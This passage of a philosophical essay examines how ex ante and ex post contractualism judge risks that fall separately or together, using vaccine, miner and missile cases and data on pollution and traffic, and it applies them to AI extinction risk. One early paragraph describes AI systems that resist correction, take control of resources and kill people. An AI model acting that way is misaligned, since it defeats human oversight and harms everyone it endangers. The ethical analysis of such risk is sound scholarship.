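# Ex ante contractualism and the risk of human extinction from AI

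## Contractualism, individual complaints and two ways of handling risk

Ex ante contractualism is the moral theory that whether a risky act is permissible depends on the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows how things will turn out. On this theory, a person has only a weak objection to a very small chance of death, even when millions of people face the same chance. The theory is a branch of contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Philosophers developed it mostly with vaccines, air travel and similar cases in mind, where a few people die and most come to no harm. By contrast, if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each living person's chance of dying in it would equal the probability that it happens. Contractualists disagree about whether the objection to such a risk is still weak.

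Developers train advanced AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing their aims in line by line, so a system can come out of training with aims that nobody chose. The worry is that if such systems became better than people at planning, science and breaking into computers, they might resist correction and take control of resources. They might then kill people to stop them interfering, perhaps with an engineered disease, or as a side effect of changing the environment that people depend on. People could also use capable systems to build biological weapons. Sceptics answer that developers will find and fix bad aims in time, or that killing every human being is much harder than this scenario implies. Informed people's estimates of the likelihood of extinction differ by orders of magnitude.

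### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's test applies to principles, meaning general rules about how people may behave. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* points out that torture does not become acceptable because the victim happens not to object, since the test is whether someone could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. One person's odd tastes don't settle the matter either, because Scanlon asks what people in a given position generally have reason to want. He also limits the theory to what people owe one another, which excludes matters such as duties to the natural environment.

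Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on what the alternatives would do to other people. Suppose a principle would leave Ann with a broken wrist, while every alternative would leave somebody else with a broken back. Ann has an objection, but she could not reasonably insist on it. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls this the Greater Burden Principle, and contractualists can use it to settle conflicts in which every option is bad for someone. One person's objection to an option is called a complaint, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose by the option compared with an alternative. Scanlon also allows complaints that are not about well-being, such as a complaint against a rule that assigns burdens by race, but the debate about risk is mostly about well-being.

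Contractualism has two rules for which complaints count and how they are compared, and Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* gives their usual names. Under the personal-reasons restriction, people may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, so nobody may object that it lowers the total amount of happiness in the world. Under the individualist restriction, complaints are compared one against one and may not be added up across people. In Curran's example, the choice is between saving a hundred people from a headache and saving one other person from death. The contractualist compares the complaint against death with each headache complaint in turn, finds it stronger every time, and so saves the one person. This procedure is called pairwise comparison, and in practice it means choosing the option against which the strongest single complaint is as weak as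 possible.

Scanlon's own example is the Transmitter Room, which Bertram (2006) reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones works at a television station, where electrical equipment has fallen on his arm. His hand is crushed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon says "many people" are watching; later versions say millions. With enough viewers, their total annoyance would exceed Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should still help Jones at once, and the individualist restriction gives that answer however large the audience is.

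In an online post about the Transmitter Room, Bertram doubted that the convictions it appeals to are commonly held. One reader replied that Jones is suffering a harm while the viewers are only missing a benefit, so anyone who thinks preventing harms is more important than providing benefits can side with Jones and still add up harms and benefits across people. This is a fair criticism of the Transmitter Room, but it does not apply to the headache example, where people on both sides face a harm and most readers still side with the one who would die.

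The individualist restriction still lets numbers matter in some cases. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. All six have the same complaint, so pairwise comparison produces a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one contractualist reply: tossing a coin would treat four of the five as if they were not there, and each of them can object to that on their own behalf. Burdens that are similar but unequal are harder for the restriction to handle. If one person faces a hundred years of agony and a million others each face one day less, strict pairwise comparison favours the one. Critics regard that as a good reason to loosen the restriction.

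### Complaints before and after the outcome

In all these examples, everyone knows what will happen to whom, which is rare in real decisions. Even someone who points a gun and pulls the trigger might not hurt anyone, because the gun may misfire. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, takes this point from the legal scholar Barbara Fried and concludes that without an account of risk, contractualism would apply to very little. Contractualists have developed two such accounts.

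Ex ante contractualists ("ex ante" means "beforehand") compare each person's prospects under the available options. A complaint is then the difference between a person's expected well-being under one option and under another, where expected well-being is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take someone whose well-being is W and who has a probability p of suffering a loss of size L. That person's expected well-being is W − pL. If an option gives the person a probability p₁ of the loss, and the alternative gives a probability p₀, the difference between the two prospects is:

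strength of complaint = (p₁ − p₀) × L

The strength of a person's complaint equals the change in probability times the size of the loss. If an option brings several possible burdens and benefits, the person's complaint is the sum of these products. Contractualism allows this addition because the burdens and benefits all fall within one life. Someone whose chance of death rises from zero to one in a thousand therefore has a complaint a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. This weakening is the small-risk discount, and its defenders argue that sensible people already treat risks to themselves in much the same way.

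Ex post contractualists ("ex post" means "afterwards") look instead at how people fare in the possible outcomes. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains this as a choice between two ways of picking people out, so it doesn't require knowing the future. We can list people by name or number, and each label refers to the same individual whatever happens. We can also use a description such as "whoever dies of this", which refers to different individuals in different outcomes. Ex post contractualists give complaints to people under descriptions of the second kind. This matters most for a statistical victim, a person who will predictably come to harm but whom nobody can identify in advance. If it is certain that someone will die, the complaint of "whoever dies" is a complaint against certain death, so it is not discounted.

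Scanlon took the ex post view in 1998. He later moved towards the ex ante view and credited the philosopher Johann Frick, who has defended it in the most detail.

The two views disagree about Side Effects, a case from Curran's chapter. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. Without treatment, exactly one of them will die, and there is no way to find out who. A pill would remove the risk for everyone but make them all nauseous, and each person would be better off accepting a one-in-a-million chance of death than taking it. Suppose, using arbitrary units, that death is a harm of 10 million and the nausea a harm of 20.

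Ex ante, each person's expected loss from going without the pill is one millionth of 10 million units, or 10 units. Taking the pill means losing 20. All million people therefore have a complaint of 10 units against the pill, and nobody has a complaint against going without it, so the ex ante contractualist withholds it. Ex post, withholding the pill leaves somebody with a complaint of 10 million units, while handing it out leaves a million people with complaints of 20 units each. The ex post contractualist compares these complaints one against one, finds the complaint against death far larger, and gives everybody the pill.

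There is a case for each answer, because the pill leaves every person on the list worse off in expectation but would save a life. Curran notes that the philosopher Stephen John calls this an "absolute prevention paradox". Contractualists forbid adding up gains and losses across people, but a utilitarian, who does add them up, would also withhold the pill, because the nausea totals 20 million units and the death 10 million. This agreement doesn't depend on the particular figures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general worry that when everyone faces the same pattern of risks and benefits, ex ante contractualism may become utilitarianism in practice.

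Ex ante and ex post contractualism no longer agree when the burden falls on someone outside the group at risk. In a case that Suikkanen takes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only one villager can work the detector, and she would get pneumonia from going out in the bad weather. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If the pneumonia is a burden of 1, each labourer has a 1% chance of a burden of 10 and so an ex ante complaint of 0.1, which is weaker than the villager's complaint of 1. The ex ante view therefore allows the villager to stay in bed, although one of the labourers is then certain to suffer the far worse injury. A utilitarian and an ex post contractualist would both clear the mine. Suikkanen finds the ex ante answer counterintuitive, and many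 people will agree.

### Risks that fall separately and risks that fall together

The formula includes one person's probability of harm but not how that person's fate is linked to anyone else's. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines this link through cases that build on work by Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. Under the first, one known man in Florida will lose his leg. The second endangers forty million Californians, and Steuwer describes three versions of that danger. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky releases a ball that kills exactly one of them. In Guns, each person has a separate gun pointed at them that fires at random. In Gas, a cloud drifts over the state that will probably be harmless but will kill everyone there if it turns toxic.

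| Case | How the deaths are linked | Each person's risk | Chance that anyone dies | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Exactly one person dies | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Each person's fate is separate | 1 in 40 million | About 63% | 1 |
| Gas | Everyone dies or nobody does | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

The risks in Guns are independent. Whether one gun fires does not affect whether the others do, and there is a 26% chance that two or more people will die. The risk in Gas is fully correlated, so either everyone exposed is harmed or nobody is. Wheel and Guns both pose a diffuse risk, which gives each of many people a small chance of harm, so that some are harmed and most are not.

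An ex ante contractualist who measures complaints by each person's chance of death finds the same complaint in all three cases. It is one forty-millionth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than the Florida man's complaint about his leg. The ex post complaint varies across the cases. In Wheel somebody is sure to die, so the complaint has full strength. In Guns, Steuwer ranks people from worst-off to best-off in each possible outcome and discounts the complaint at each rank by the chance that the person at that rank is unharmed. The worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, has a 63% chance of dying. In Gas the risk is one in forty million at every rank, so the ex post complaint is as weak as the ex ante one.

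AI catastrophe is the same kind of risk as Gas. Curran's chapter lists rogue AI with asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as dangers that will kill either a great many people or nobody. In the 2025 article's hypothetical example, a country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe. A philanthropist called Arthur can either halve that risk by funding AI security research or fund treatment that will save ten dying patients. The research saves fifty lives on average, but there is no possible outcome in which fifty people die, and Curran argues that Arthur cannot justify letting the ten patients die on the grounds that he expects to save fifty others. The research lowers each citizen's chance of death by one in two million, while the treatment lowers each patient's by nearly one.

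Arthur is deciding whether to reduce a danger he did not create, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system adds a risk that people did not face before. The formula gives the same figure for both if the change in probability is the same. But many people think harming someone is harder to justify than failing to help, and a contractualist can weight the two complaints differently for that reason. The competing complaints may also differ. If Arthur spends his money on reducing the risk, ten people it could have saved will die, whereas there may be nobody with a comparable complaint if the company does not build its system. Failing to reduce a risk can still be wrong under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, which requires people to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when they can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice.

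People sometimes call the harm in a catastrophe "concentrated", which can wrongly suggest that the danger falls on only a few people. Steuwer applies the word to Wheel, where all the risk lies in the death of one person. In an extinction risk, the deaths are concentrated in one possible outcome, but everybody is equally exposed, and nobody's risk shrinks because others share it. Suppose a product is certain to kill 80 of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and nobody can tell which. Each person's risk is one in a hundred million. If an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk is 1%. When risks are fully correlated, each person's risk equals the probability of the catastrophe, however many others would die in it. That probability can still be small, as in Gas, where each Californian's risk is one in forty million.

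## Why ex ante contractualists discount small risks

Almost every useful activity puts somebody in danger. Workers die building bridges, and a vaccine given to enough people may kill a few of them. On the ex post view, every statistical victim has a complaint of full strength, so a contractualist has to forbid the bridge, because no driver loses anything comparable to a life by taking a longer route. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, imagines a person who learns in advance that she will be the one to die so that others can avoid chicken pox or a traffic jam. She would reject the rule permitting the risk, and nearly every such rule puts somebody in her position. Fried calls the result "moral gridlock", a term borrowed from John Broome. Elizabeth Ashford discussed the same difficulty in *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003).

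In 1998, Scanlon tried to allow for ordinary projects that risk injury. He thought that rescuers must free Jones from electrical equipment at once, but that a broadcaster may build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as his, provided it takes adequate precautions and has the workers' consent. Fried suspects that Scanlon is relying on a contrast between certain harm and mere risk, and she argues that this contrast depends on how one describes the act. Suppose a health service plans to give ten million people a flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million. The programme can accurately be described either as exposing each recipient to a tiny risk or as likely to kill about ten people.

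Ex ante contractualists describe risk person by person because they hold that complaints belong to individuals, so the risk that counts is the one each individual runs. They also need no separate rule for certain harm, which is a risk with a probability of one.

Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, used this idea against the charge that contractualists end up adding harms across people. According to the charge, anyone who allows the bridge has already let many small conveniences outweigh a death, and so has no principled way to stop the football viewers from outweighing Jones. An ex ante contractualist can answer that the bridge is acceptable if, for each resident, being able to use it is worth their own small chance of dying because of it. This comparison is made separately for each person, so nobody adds up the conveniences. Jones is worse off if the transmitter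 stays on, so nobody can offer him the same justification.

Rahul Kumar's *Risking and Wronging* (2015) is more concerned with how people relate to one another. Kumar describes contractualism as resting on a relationship whose ideal form is "mutual recognition" (quoted in Zameska 2025, *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*). This helps explain why risks should be assessed as they stood at the time of acting. A careful driver who hits a child through bad luck has done something terrible, but most people would not say that she failed to respect the child. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone did fail to respect the people on the road. Whether someone treated others properly seems to depend on the risks they knowingly took, rather than on the outcome, which nobody knew when they acted.

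### Frick's vaccine cases

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) is the fullest defence of the ex ante view. In its central example, which Rüger sets out in order to criticise it, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Rüger measures well-being on a scale where full health is 10, life with one paralysed leg is 8 and death is 0.

| Vaccine | Effect | Each child's expected well-being | Deaths |
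|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but the virus paralyses one leg | 8 | None |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance that the vaccine fails | 9.99 | About 1,000 |
| 3 | The vaccine fails for 1,000 children whom doctors can already name, because of their genes | 10 for 999,000 children, 0 for the other 1,000 | Exactly 1,000 |

Frick calls the children who would die under Vaccine 2 "luckless" and those who would die under Vaccine 3 "doomed". Before anyone receives Vaccine 2, every child has the same excellent prospects, whereas a doomed child has no prospects under Vaccine 3.

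Suppose first that the choice is between Vaccines 1 and 2 and that only one child, Ann, has been exposed to the virus. Someone who cared only about Ann's interests would give her Vaccine 2, because her expected well-being would be 9.99 rather than 8. Frick points out that the case with a million children consists of a million cases like Ann's. If Vaccine 2 is right for each child considered alone, it is hard to see how it could be wrong for all of them together. This argument relies on a principle called ex ante Pareto: if one option gives every person better prospects than any other option does, we should choose it.

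Vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail for some of the million children, and about a thousand families will lose a child who would have survived with a limp under Vaccine 1. The ex ante contractualist can still tell each of those families that the doctors chose what was best for their child given everything they knew. If the doctors had picked Vaccine 1, they would have had to tell a million families that they chose something worse for each child. Rüger rejects Frick's conclusion but admits to finding this argument "very seductive".

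About as many children die with Vaccine 3 as with Vaccine 2, but an ex ante contractualist rejects Vaccine 3. A doomed child loses 8 units if the doctors use it instead of Vaccine 1, whereas each of the other children loses only 2 if they use Vaccine 1. The doctors could not tell a doomed child's parents that they had acted in the child's interest. An ex post contractualist would prefer Vaccine 1 to both others and would probably be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3. Frick thinks this view overlooks the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing who will die.

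The risk this reasoning allows depends heavily on how the outcomes are scored. Vaccine 2 comes out ahead as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99. But if it is worth 8, the same reasoning would favour a vaccine that failed for 19% of the children and killed about 190,000 of them. Few parents would accept those odds for their own child, so 8 is probably too low. Even so, an ex ante contractualist sets no separate limit on the number of deaths, provided each person's prospects are good enough.

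Not everyone agrees that an arrangement is acceptable whenever it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Fried discusses two cases from Frances Kamm. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulance speed when this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks it clearly wrong for the town also to arrange that the driver cannot brake for a pedestrian when braking would mean that five patients die. This too would improve everyone's chances of survival at the time the town decides, but Kamm objects because once the ambulance is heading for a particular pedestrian, running her over is no longer in her interest. Frick can agree with Kamm, since he requires every stage of a policy to be justifiable when someone carries it out.

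*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot properly account for compensating the victims of risky but socially useful activities. Fried treats permission and compensation as separate questions, so a defender of ex ante contractualism could accept this criticism and still hold that the activity was permissible. But many people find such activities acceptable partly because the victims will be looked after, and a defender who separates the two questions can no longer appeal to that reason.

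### The trapped miner

Vaccine 2 gives everyone better prospects than Vaccine 1 does. Frick also considers a case in which people's interests conflict from the start. In this case, Jones is a miner trapped in a shaft, and he will die unless his employers pay for an expensive rescue. They could instead spend the same money to make the mine safer for the hundred other people who will ever work there, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, and the rescue would save one.

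Frick would rescue Jones. He asks us to imagine that only one other miner stands to gain from the safety work. Hardly anyone would leave Jones to die to lower that miner's risk by two percentage points. Adding more miners does not make any one of them worse off, so each of the hundred has the same complaint as this one, a fiftieth as strong as Jones's. Under the individualist restriction, these complaints cannot be added together.

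According to Frick, an ex post contractualist would have to abandon Jones, because two future victims with full complaints would outnumber him. Frick regards this as hidden aggregation, in which many small risks, spread over different possible futures, combine into one large complaint that no actual miner has. Rüger replies that two deaths is only an average. The chance that the safety work would save at least two miners is about 60%, so an ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account and might still rescue Jones. Rüger also denies that this kind of adding up is objectionable, because one of the hundred miners who each run a small risk may suffer an entire death, whereas nobody suffers the sum of a million people's headaches.

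The second reply is stronger. Contractualists refuse to add up headaches because no single person bears the total, and that reason does not apply to a miner who dies. Frick can still say that, when the employers decide, there is no particular miner to whom they would owe an apology for rescuing Jones. That matters only if a complaint must belong to a known person, which is what the two sides disagree about.

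### One known person against a thousand unknown people

Frick's conclusion becomes harder to accept as the numbers grow. Critics call this the statistical lives problem, and an online discussion of *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, contains an example of it. The post argues that contractualists should favour charities like the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets, over work on reducing existential risk, partly because any particular future person is so unlikely ever to exist.

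One commenter gives the example of two missiles circling the earth, with time to shoot down only one. If the first gets through, it will kill Bob, who is alone in a large field. If the second gets through, it will kill a thousand people who live in large cities, but nobody can tell which thousand. If a hundred million people live in those cities, each has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, so each has a complaint 100,000 times weaker than Bob's. An ex ante contractualist should therefore save Bob, even though a thousand people will certainly die as a result.

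The commenter adds that the second missile could kill a billion people without changing the result. If there were two billion people in the cities, each would have a 50% chance of dying, and Bob's complaint would still be twice as strong as anyone else's. His priority would end only if everyone exposed to the second missile were sure to die, since each of them would then have a complaint as strong as his.

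Another participant in the debate on *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argued that the same reasoning undermines the post's conclusion. Suppose Mary will die painfully without a treatment that costs a billion dollars. The same sum spent on bed nets could save tens or hundreds of thousands of lives, but a net might lower each recipient's chance of death by only 0.3 percentage points. Mary's complaint is therefore over 300 times stronger than any recipient's. If a contractualist favors funding bed nets over helping distant future people because the benefits are more certain, it seems they should favor treating Mary over funding bed nets for the same reason.

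Bob Fischer, who defended the post in the discussion, accepted that the statistical lives problem is bad but did not think it fatal. He thought every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere, so it is better to consult several than to follow one everywhere. He also thought the ex ante verdict gets something right, since we ought to protect those we know to be most vulnerable, even if the group does somewhat worse. The cost of a rescue can also weaken a person's claim to it, which might deal with Mary's billion dollars but would not help with the missiles, where shooting down either one costs the same. Another contributor suggested letting risks of death add up across people while still ignoring trivial complaints. That would support saving the thousand, but only by loosening the individualist restriction.

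Frick himself says that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" in a version of the case with a thousand other miners instead of a hundred, where the safety work would save twenty lives on average. At some number of expected deaths, which might be more or less than twenty, he thinks the employers should let Jones die. He argues that contractualist reasons are not the only moral reasons, and that "a much greater loss of life" can outweigh Jones's complaint. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly found that the ex ante view matches intuitions in many cases of disease prevention, but doubted that it could match all of them or supply a complete ethics of risk.

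This concession avoids the worst verdicts but weakens the theory considerably. Scanlon had already confined contractualism to what people owe one another, and Frick now needs other principles even within that limited area. Rüger objects that a theory is hard to test if it can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer, and adds that ex post contractualists could rescue their own view in the same way. They could say, for example, that Vaccine 1 minimises the strongest complaint but that a million paralysed legs are too much to accept. Fischer's defence of contractualism is also hard to reconcile with Frick's. Fischer answered the objection that what we owe to each other is only one part of morality by suggesting that it might take priority over the other parts. If it does, the thousand die, because the greater loss of life cannot outweigh Bob's complaint.

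Frick's concession would also let him condemn a small risk to the whole of humanity, even if every individual complaint were weak, because everyone's life would be at stake. But his reason would be the total loss of life, and contractualists exclude reasons of that kind when they decide what people owe to each other.

Zameska has recently argued that ex post contractualists should sometimes favour identified people too. Suppose that someone must either fire a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The probability of killing someone is the same either way. Zameska would destroy the box, arguing that contractualists owe justification to actual people and the box may well be empty. If it is empty, sparing the box would endanger a real person for nobody's sake. This argument does not support favouring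 Bob, however, because the thousand people whom the other missile will kill certainly exist, even though nobody knows their names.

### Finding out who the victim is

Under ex ante contractualism, whether a choice is permissible can depend on whether anyone knows who it will harm. Rüger imagines a variant of Vaccine 3 in which doctors have tested all the children and know that exactly a thousand are doomed, but a computer failure has destroyed the list. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being doomed, the same as under Vaccine 2, so an ex ante contractualist should allow the vaccine. If a technician then recovers the list, the vaccine becomes impermissible, although the same children would die if it were used. Suikkanen likewise objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are.

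Frick cannot reply that the luckless are victims of real chance while the doomed are not, because he uses "probability" to mean what the available evidence supports, not chance in the physical world. Discounting complaints by objective risk, as Steuwer would, is a different theory.

Rüger's main counterexample is a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. The villain will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the others, where the glass will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently disfigure the hostages, leaving each at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. Somebody else has to choose which, and if they refuse, all 26 will die. When the chooser can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will protect her, because she would lose 10 units and each of the others only half a unit.

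If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante contractualist therefore lets him kill whoever is in the ordinary box, even though that person is certain to die and the death only spares 25 people from scars.

Frick's appeal to other moral reasons does not help here, because a utilitarian would make the same choice. The choice also depends on the number of hostages. With these figures, the ex ante contractualist protects the person in the ordinary box if there are fewer than 21 hostages and sacrifices that person if there are more. Frick calls this sort of result "counting the numbers without aggregating", because a larger group changes each hostage's own odds. Rüger thinks contractualists should find the result alarming, because the harm to the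 person who dies is the same however many others there are.

A defender of the ex ante view can say that learning a name changes what the person deciding can honestly tell each of the others. While the boxes are opaque, every hostage has reason to agree to the shot at the ordinary box, but once the boxes are clear, Zeta no longer does. That answer is consistent, but it seems to reward people for not finding out who will be harmed. Frick partly guards against this. He defends giving a vaccine when doctors could identify the doomed children only through a very expensive test, because there are "justifiable limits" on what they must spend to learn more about each child. If the test were cheap, the doctors could not use that defence.

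## Air pollution, vaccines and traffic as risks spread over many people

Frick's vaccines are invented, but the usual examples of diffuse risk are real: air pollution, road traffic and vaccination. The risk to any one person from a vaccination is tiny, while the risk from air pollution or traffic is tiny only if we count a single source, such as one car.

### How large the risks are

Of the three risks, air pollution kills the most people. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths to it in 2023, about one in eight of all deaths. Of these, it attributes 4.9 million to fine particles in outdoor air, 2.8 million to smoke from household fuel and 470,000 to ozone, with some overlap. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a lower estimate of 6.7 million a year. Researchers produce such figures by estimating how much pollution people breathe and then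 modelling how far this raises their risk of various diseases, as Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* (2026) explains. They don't count individual deaths because a doctor can record that a patient died of a stroke but usually cannot tell whether cleaner air would have prevented it.

WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reports a higher estimate of 1.34 million for 2023, from the Global Burden of Disease study. Some disagreement is to be expected, since only about a third of the 61 million deaths from all causes in 2023 were reported with a cause, according to WHO (2026) estimates.

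The total of 61 million deaths also gives a rough lifetime risk. If air pollution causes one death in eight, and that share stays the same, the average person has about a 1 in 8 chance of dying from it. The same calculation for traffic gives about 1 in 50. Over a single year, in a world of roughly 8 billion people, the risks are about 1 in 1,000 for air pollution and 1 in 7,000 for traffic.

The yellow fever vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can, very rarely, kill. In US safety monitoring, about three doses in a million have led to a severe illness in which the virus spreads through the organs, and around half of those patients die. That is one or two deaths per million doses, with a higher rate among people over sixty. One dose normally protects for life, so the risk from a dose is also the lifetime risk.

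| Source of risk | Average person's risk of death | Are the harms correlated? | Are some deaths nearly certain? | Who benefits? | Can people opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 1 in 1,000 a year; 1 in 8 over a lifetime | Only partly, through shared exposure | Yes | Users of the energy, goods and transport that cause it | Hardly |
| Road traffic | 1 in 7,000 a year; 1 in 50 over a lifetime | Only within a crash | Yes | Road users, and anyone who relies on deliveries or ambulances | Only in part |
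| Yellow fever vaccine | 1 or 2 in a million per dose | No | Yes, in a campaign of many millions | Mainly the person vaccinated | Usually, though some countries require it for entry |
| AI catastrophe that kills everyone | The probability of the catastrophe | Fully | No | Developers and users, and perhaps everyone | No |

These averages hide large differences between people. Death rates from air pollution are five to ten times higher in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, according to the Health Effects Institute. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that low- and middle-income countries also have 92% of the world's road deaths but only around 60% of its vehicles, and more than half of those who die on the roads worldwide are not in a car. An ex ante contractualist must consider the person with the strongest complaint, who is more likely to be a pedestrian in a poor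 country than someone facing the average risk.

The size of the loss varies too. Someone who dies in a crash at twenty loses more than someone whose heart disease kills them a few years early. Still, air pollution does more than shorten the lives of very old people by a few months. The Health Effects Institute (2025) attributes 6.8 million deaths and 161 million lost years of healthy life to chronic diseases caused by air pollution. That is about 24 years per death, although some of those years are lost to illness rather than early death.

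### One journey and all traffic

In *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, Potter reports 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a ten-mile drive has about a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, and the risk to any particular bystander is far smaller. Fifty years of driving 12,000 miles a year carries only about a 0.6% chance of a death, including the driver's own. Billions of such journeys together produce a lifetime risk of 1 in 50. Pollution risks add up in the same way. If the smoke from one power station kills ten people a year among ten million living downwind, it exposes each of them to a yearly risk of one in a million, while their risk from all pollution could be a thousand times greater.

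The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether the contractualist judges one journey or the whole practice of driving, because a pedestrian's risk accumulates over everybody's journeys, while a driver's benefit accumulates only over that driver's own. For any single trip, the driver's convenience easily outweighs the pedestrian's minute risk. For traffic as a whole, the pedestrian can complain of a two-percentage-point chance of death, which is as much as each of Frick's hundred miners stood to gain from the safety work. This complaint is only a fiftieth as strong as one against certain death, but it is still serious, and the small-risk discount alone is not enough to dismiss it.

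A better reason for most people to accept roads is that they gain more from them than they lose. Without traffic they would have trouble getting food, work and medical care, and some would die for lack of an ambulance. This reason is much weaker for someone who lives beside a motorway and rarely travels. Household smoke is different because the people who breathe it are mostly the families who cook over the fire, and many of them have no cleaner fuel.

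People can also object to the risks of traffic without wanting to abolish it. Yunmeng Cai, whom *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* cites, argues that people can reject a level of risk if a lower level would bring similar benefits. According to the WHO, the rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025 while the world gained more than a billion vehicles. Evidently, people could have had vehicles without much of the earlier risk. The fact that societies tolerate a risk is therefore poor evidence that it was justified, and anyone who uses traffic or pollution as a precedent for another danger has to show that the precedent was itself acceptable.

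The comparison with AI must also use the same unit on both sides. One car should be compared with one decision by one developer, and all traffic with AI development as a whole. If that development has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person's risk is half the average lifetime risk from traffic and less than a tenth of that from air pollution. The AI risk would look larger if measured per year. Spread over a decade, 1% is about 1 in 1,000 annually, the same as air pollution, and extinction would kill children as well as the old. But someone who thinks 1% is obviously too much to impose on a person cannot defend that view by saying that ordinary practices impose only tiny risks. Vaccination is the exception, because the risk from the yellow fever vaccine is tiny however it is measured.

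### The prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In figures he used, mothers under thirty each had less than a one-in-1,000 chance of having a child with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had half of all such children. Mothers of forty and over, whose individual chances were far higher, had 13%. A health service that attends only to high-risk people can therefore miss most of the cases. Measures that reach everybody often prevent more cases but benefit each person very little, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

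In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John, a philosopher of public health, tells a story that shows how hard the idea is to absorb. An epidemiologist who had just given a stirring talk on Rose was angry that a friend had been fined for driving slightly over 80 on the motorway, and wanted the police to go after boy-racers instead. By Rose's reasoning, slowing down many moderately fast drivers may save more lives. John suspects that such reactions arise because people have two real moral concerns, one for total health and one for whoever is in most danger, rather than because of poor arithmetic.

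Ex ante contractualism explains the second concern. Suppose a health service can afford one of two programmes. The first would halve a 1-in-1,000 risk of death for two million people, saving a thousand lives on average. The second would cut the risk from 30% to 10% for a thousand very sick people, saving two hundred on average. A utilitarian chooses the first programme. But the second would lower each sick person's risk by 20 percentage points, while the first would lower each recipient's risk by only 0.05 points. The complaints of the sick are therefore 400 times stronger, so the ex ante contractualist chooses the second. According to John, the theory fits intuitions in such cases on any interpretation of probability, so the fit does not depend on each patient having a physical chance of death. That would be an advantage, since a person's risk depends partly on which group statisticians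 have put them in.

In this example, the two programmes compete for money. Often a measure's only drawback is the nuisance it causes, and Thompson (2016) asks whether governments should go ahead with measures such as compulsory seatbelts or mass immunisation when the typical person is not expected to gain. For an ex ante contractualist, a small gain is enough if the nuisance is smaller still. If wearing a seatbelt is worth it for each driver, nobody has to give anything up for anyone else, so there is no moral conflict. The difficult measures are those that save lives but place a burden on every participant that outweighs their expected benefit, like the nauseating pill in Side Effects, where there is no vulnerable group to favour.

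### Paying the people who are harmed

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Richard Endörfer begins his objection about compensation with a case from Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. A piece falls off an aircraft and hits him, and he loses an arm. Each of the ten million people in Jeb's position has a lifetime risk of one in a million, so about ten of them will be hit.

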